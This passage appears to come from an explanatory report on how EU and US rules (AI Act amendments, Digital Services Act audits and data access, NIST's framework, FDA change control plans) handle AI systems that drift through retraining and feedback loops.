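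It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. The Act defines a related term, *substantial modification*, to cover only changes that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under that definition, planned monthly retraining wouldn't count, even if the retrained models gradually changed their users a great deal.

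The amendments also let operators, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A lender could use such data to check whether its interest rates were pushing one ethnic group into default and so lowering that group's future credit scores.

### Access to platforms' data

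The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires large video services and social networks to assess the systemic risks their services create, take measures against those risks and undergo independent audits. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make these assessments and audits the first step in reviewing AI systems built into very large platforms.

The amendments also make the European Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcing the AI Act on those platforms. In cases within its remit, the office can order operators to give it access to their systems and to keep the data and documents it needs. The power to make companies keep records could matter a great deal for studying drift, because nobody can replay stored inputs through a deleted model.

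Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They could use the data to check for missing overlap, or to reanalyse an experiment that the platform had already run. But access to the data doesn't let them randomise the platform's recommendations. If a platform has always used a deterministic recommender and never kept a holdout, the researchers will find it as hard to separate the causes as the platform's own engineers do.

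### US guidance

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It recommends that organisations monitor systems in use and plan for incidents and changes, but largely lets them choose their methods.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes future changes to an AI model and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. If the plan includes retraining, the manufacturer should state in it how it will handle data from patients whose treatment depended on the model's earlier predictions. Otherwise a readmission model could learn to predict low risk for patients who avoided readmission because its earlier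 predictions led to treatment, and still pass every planned accuracy test.
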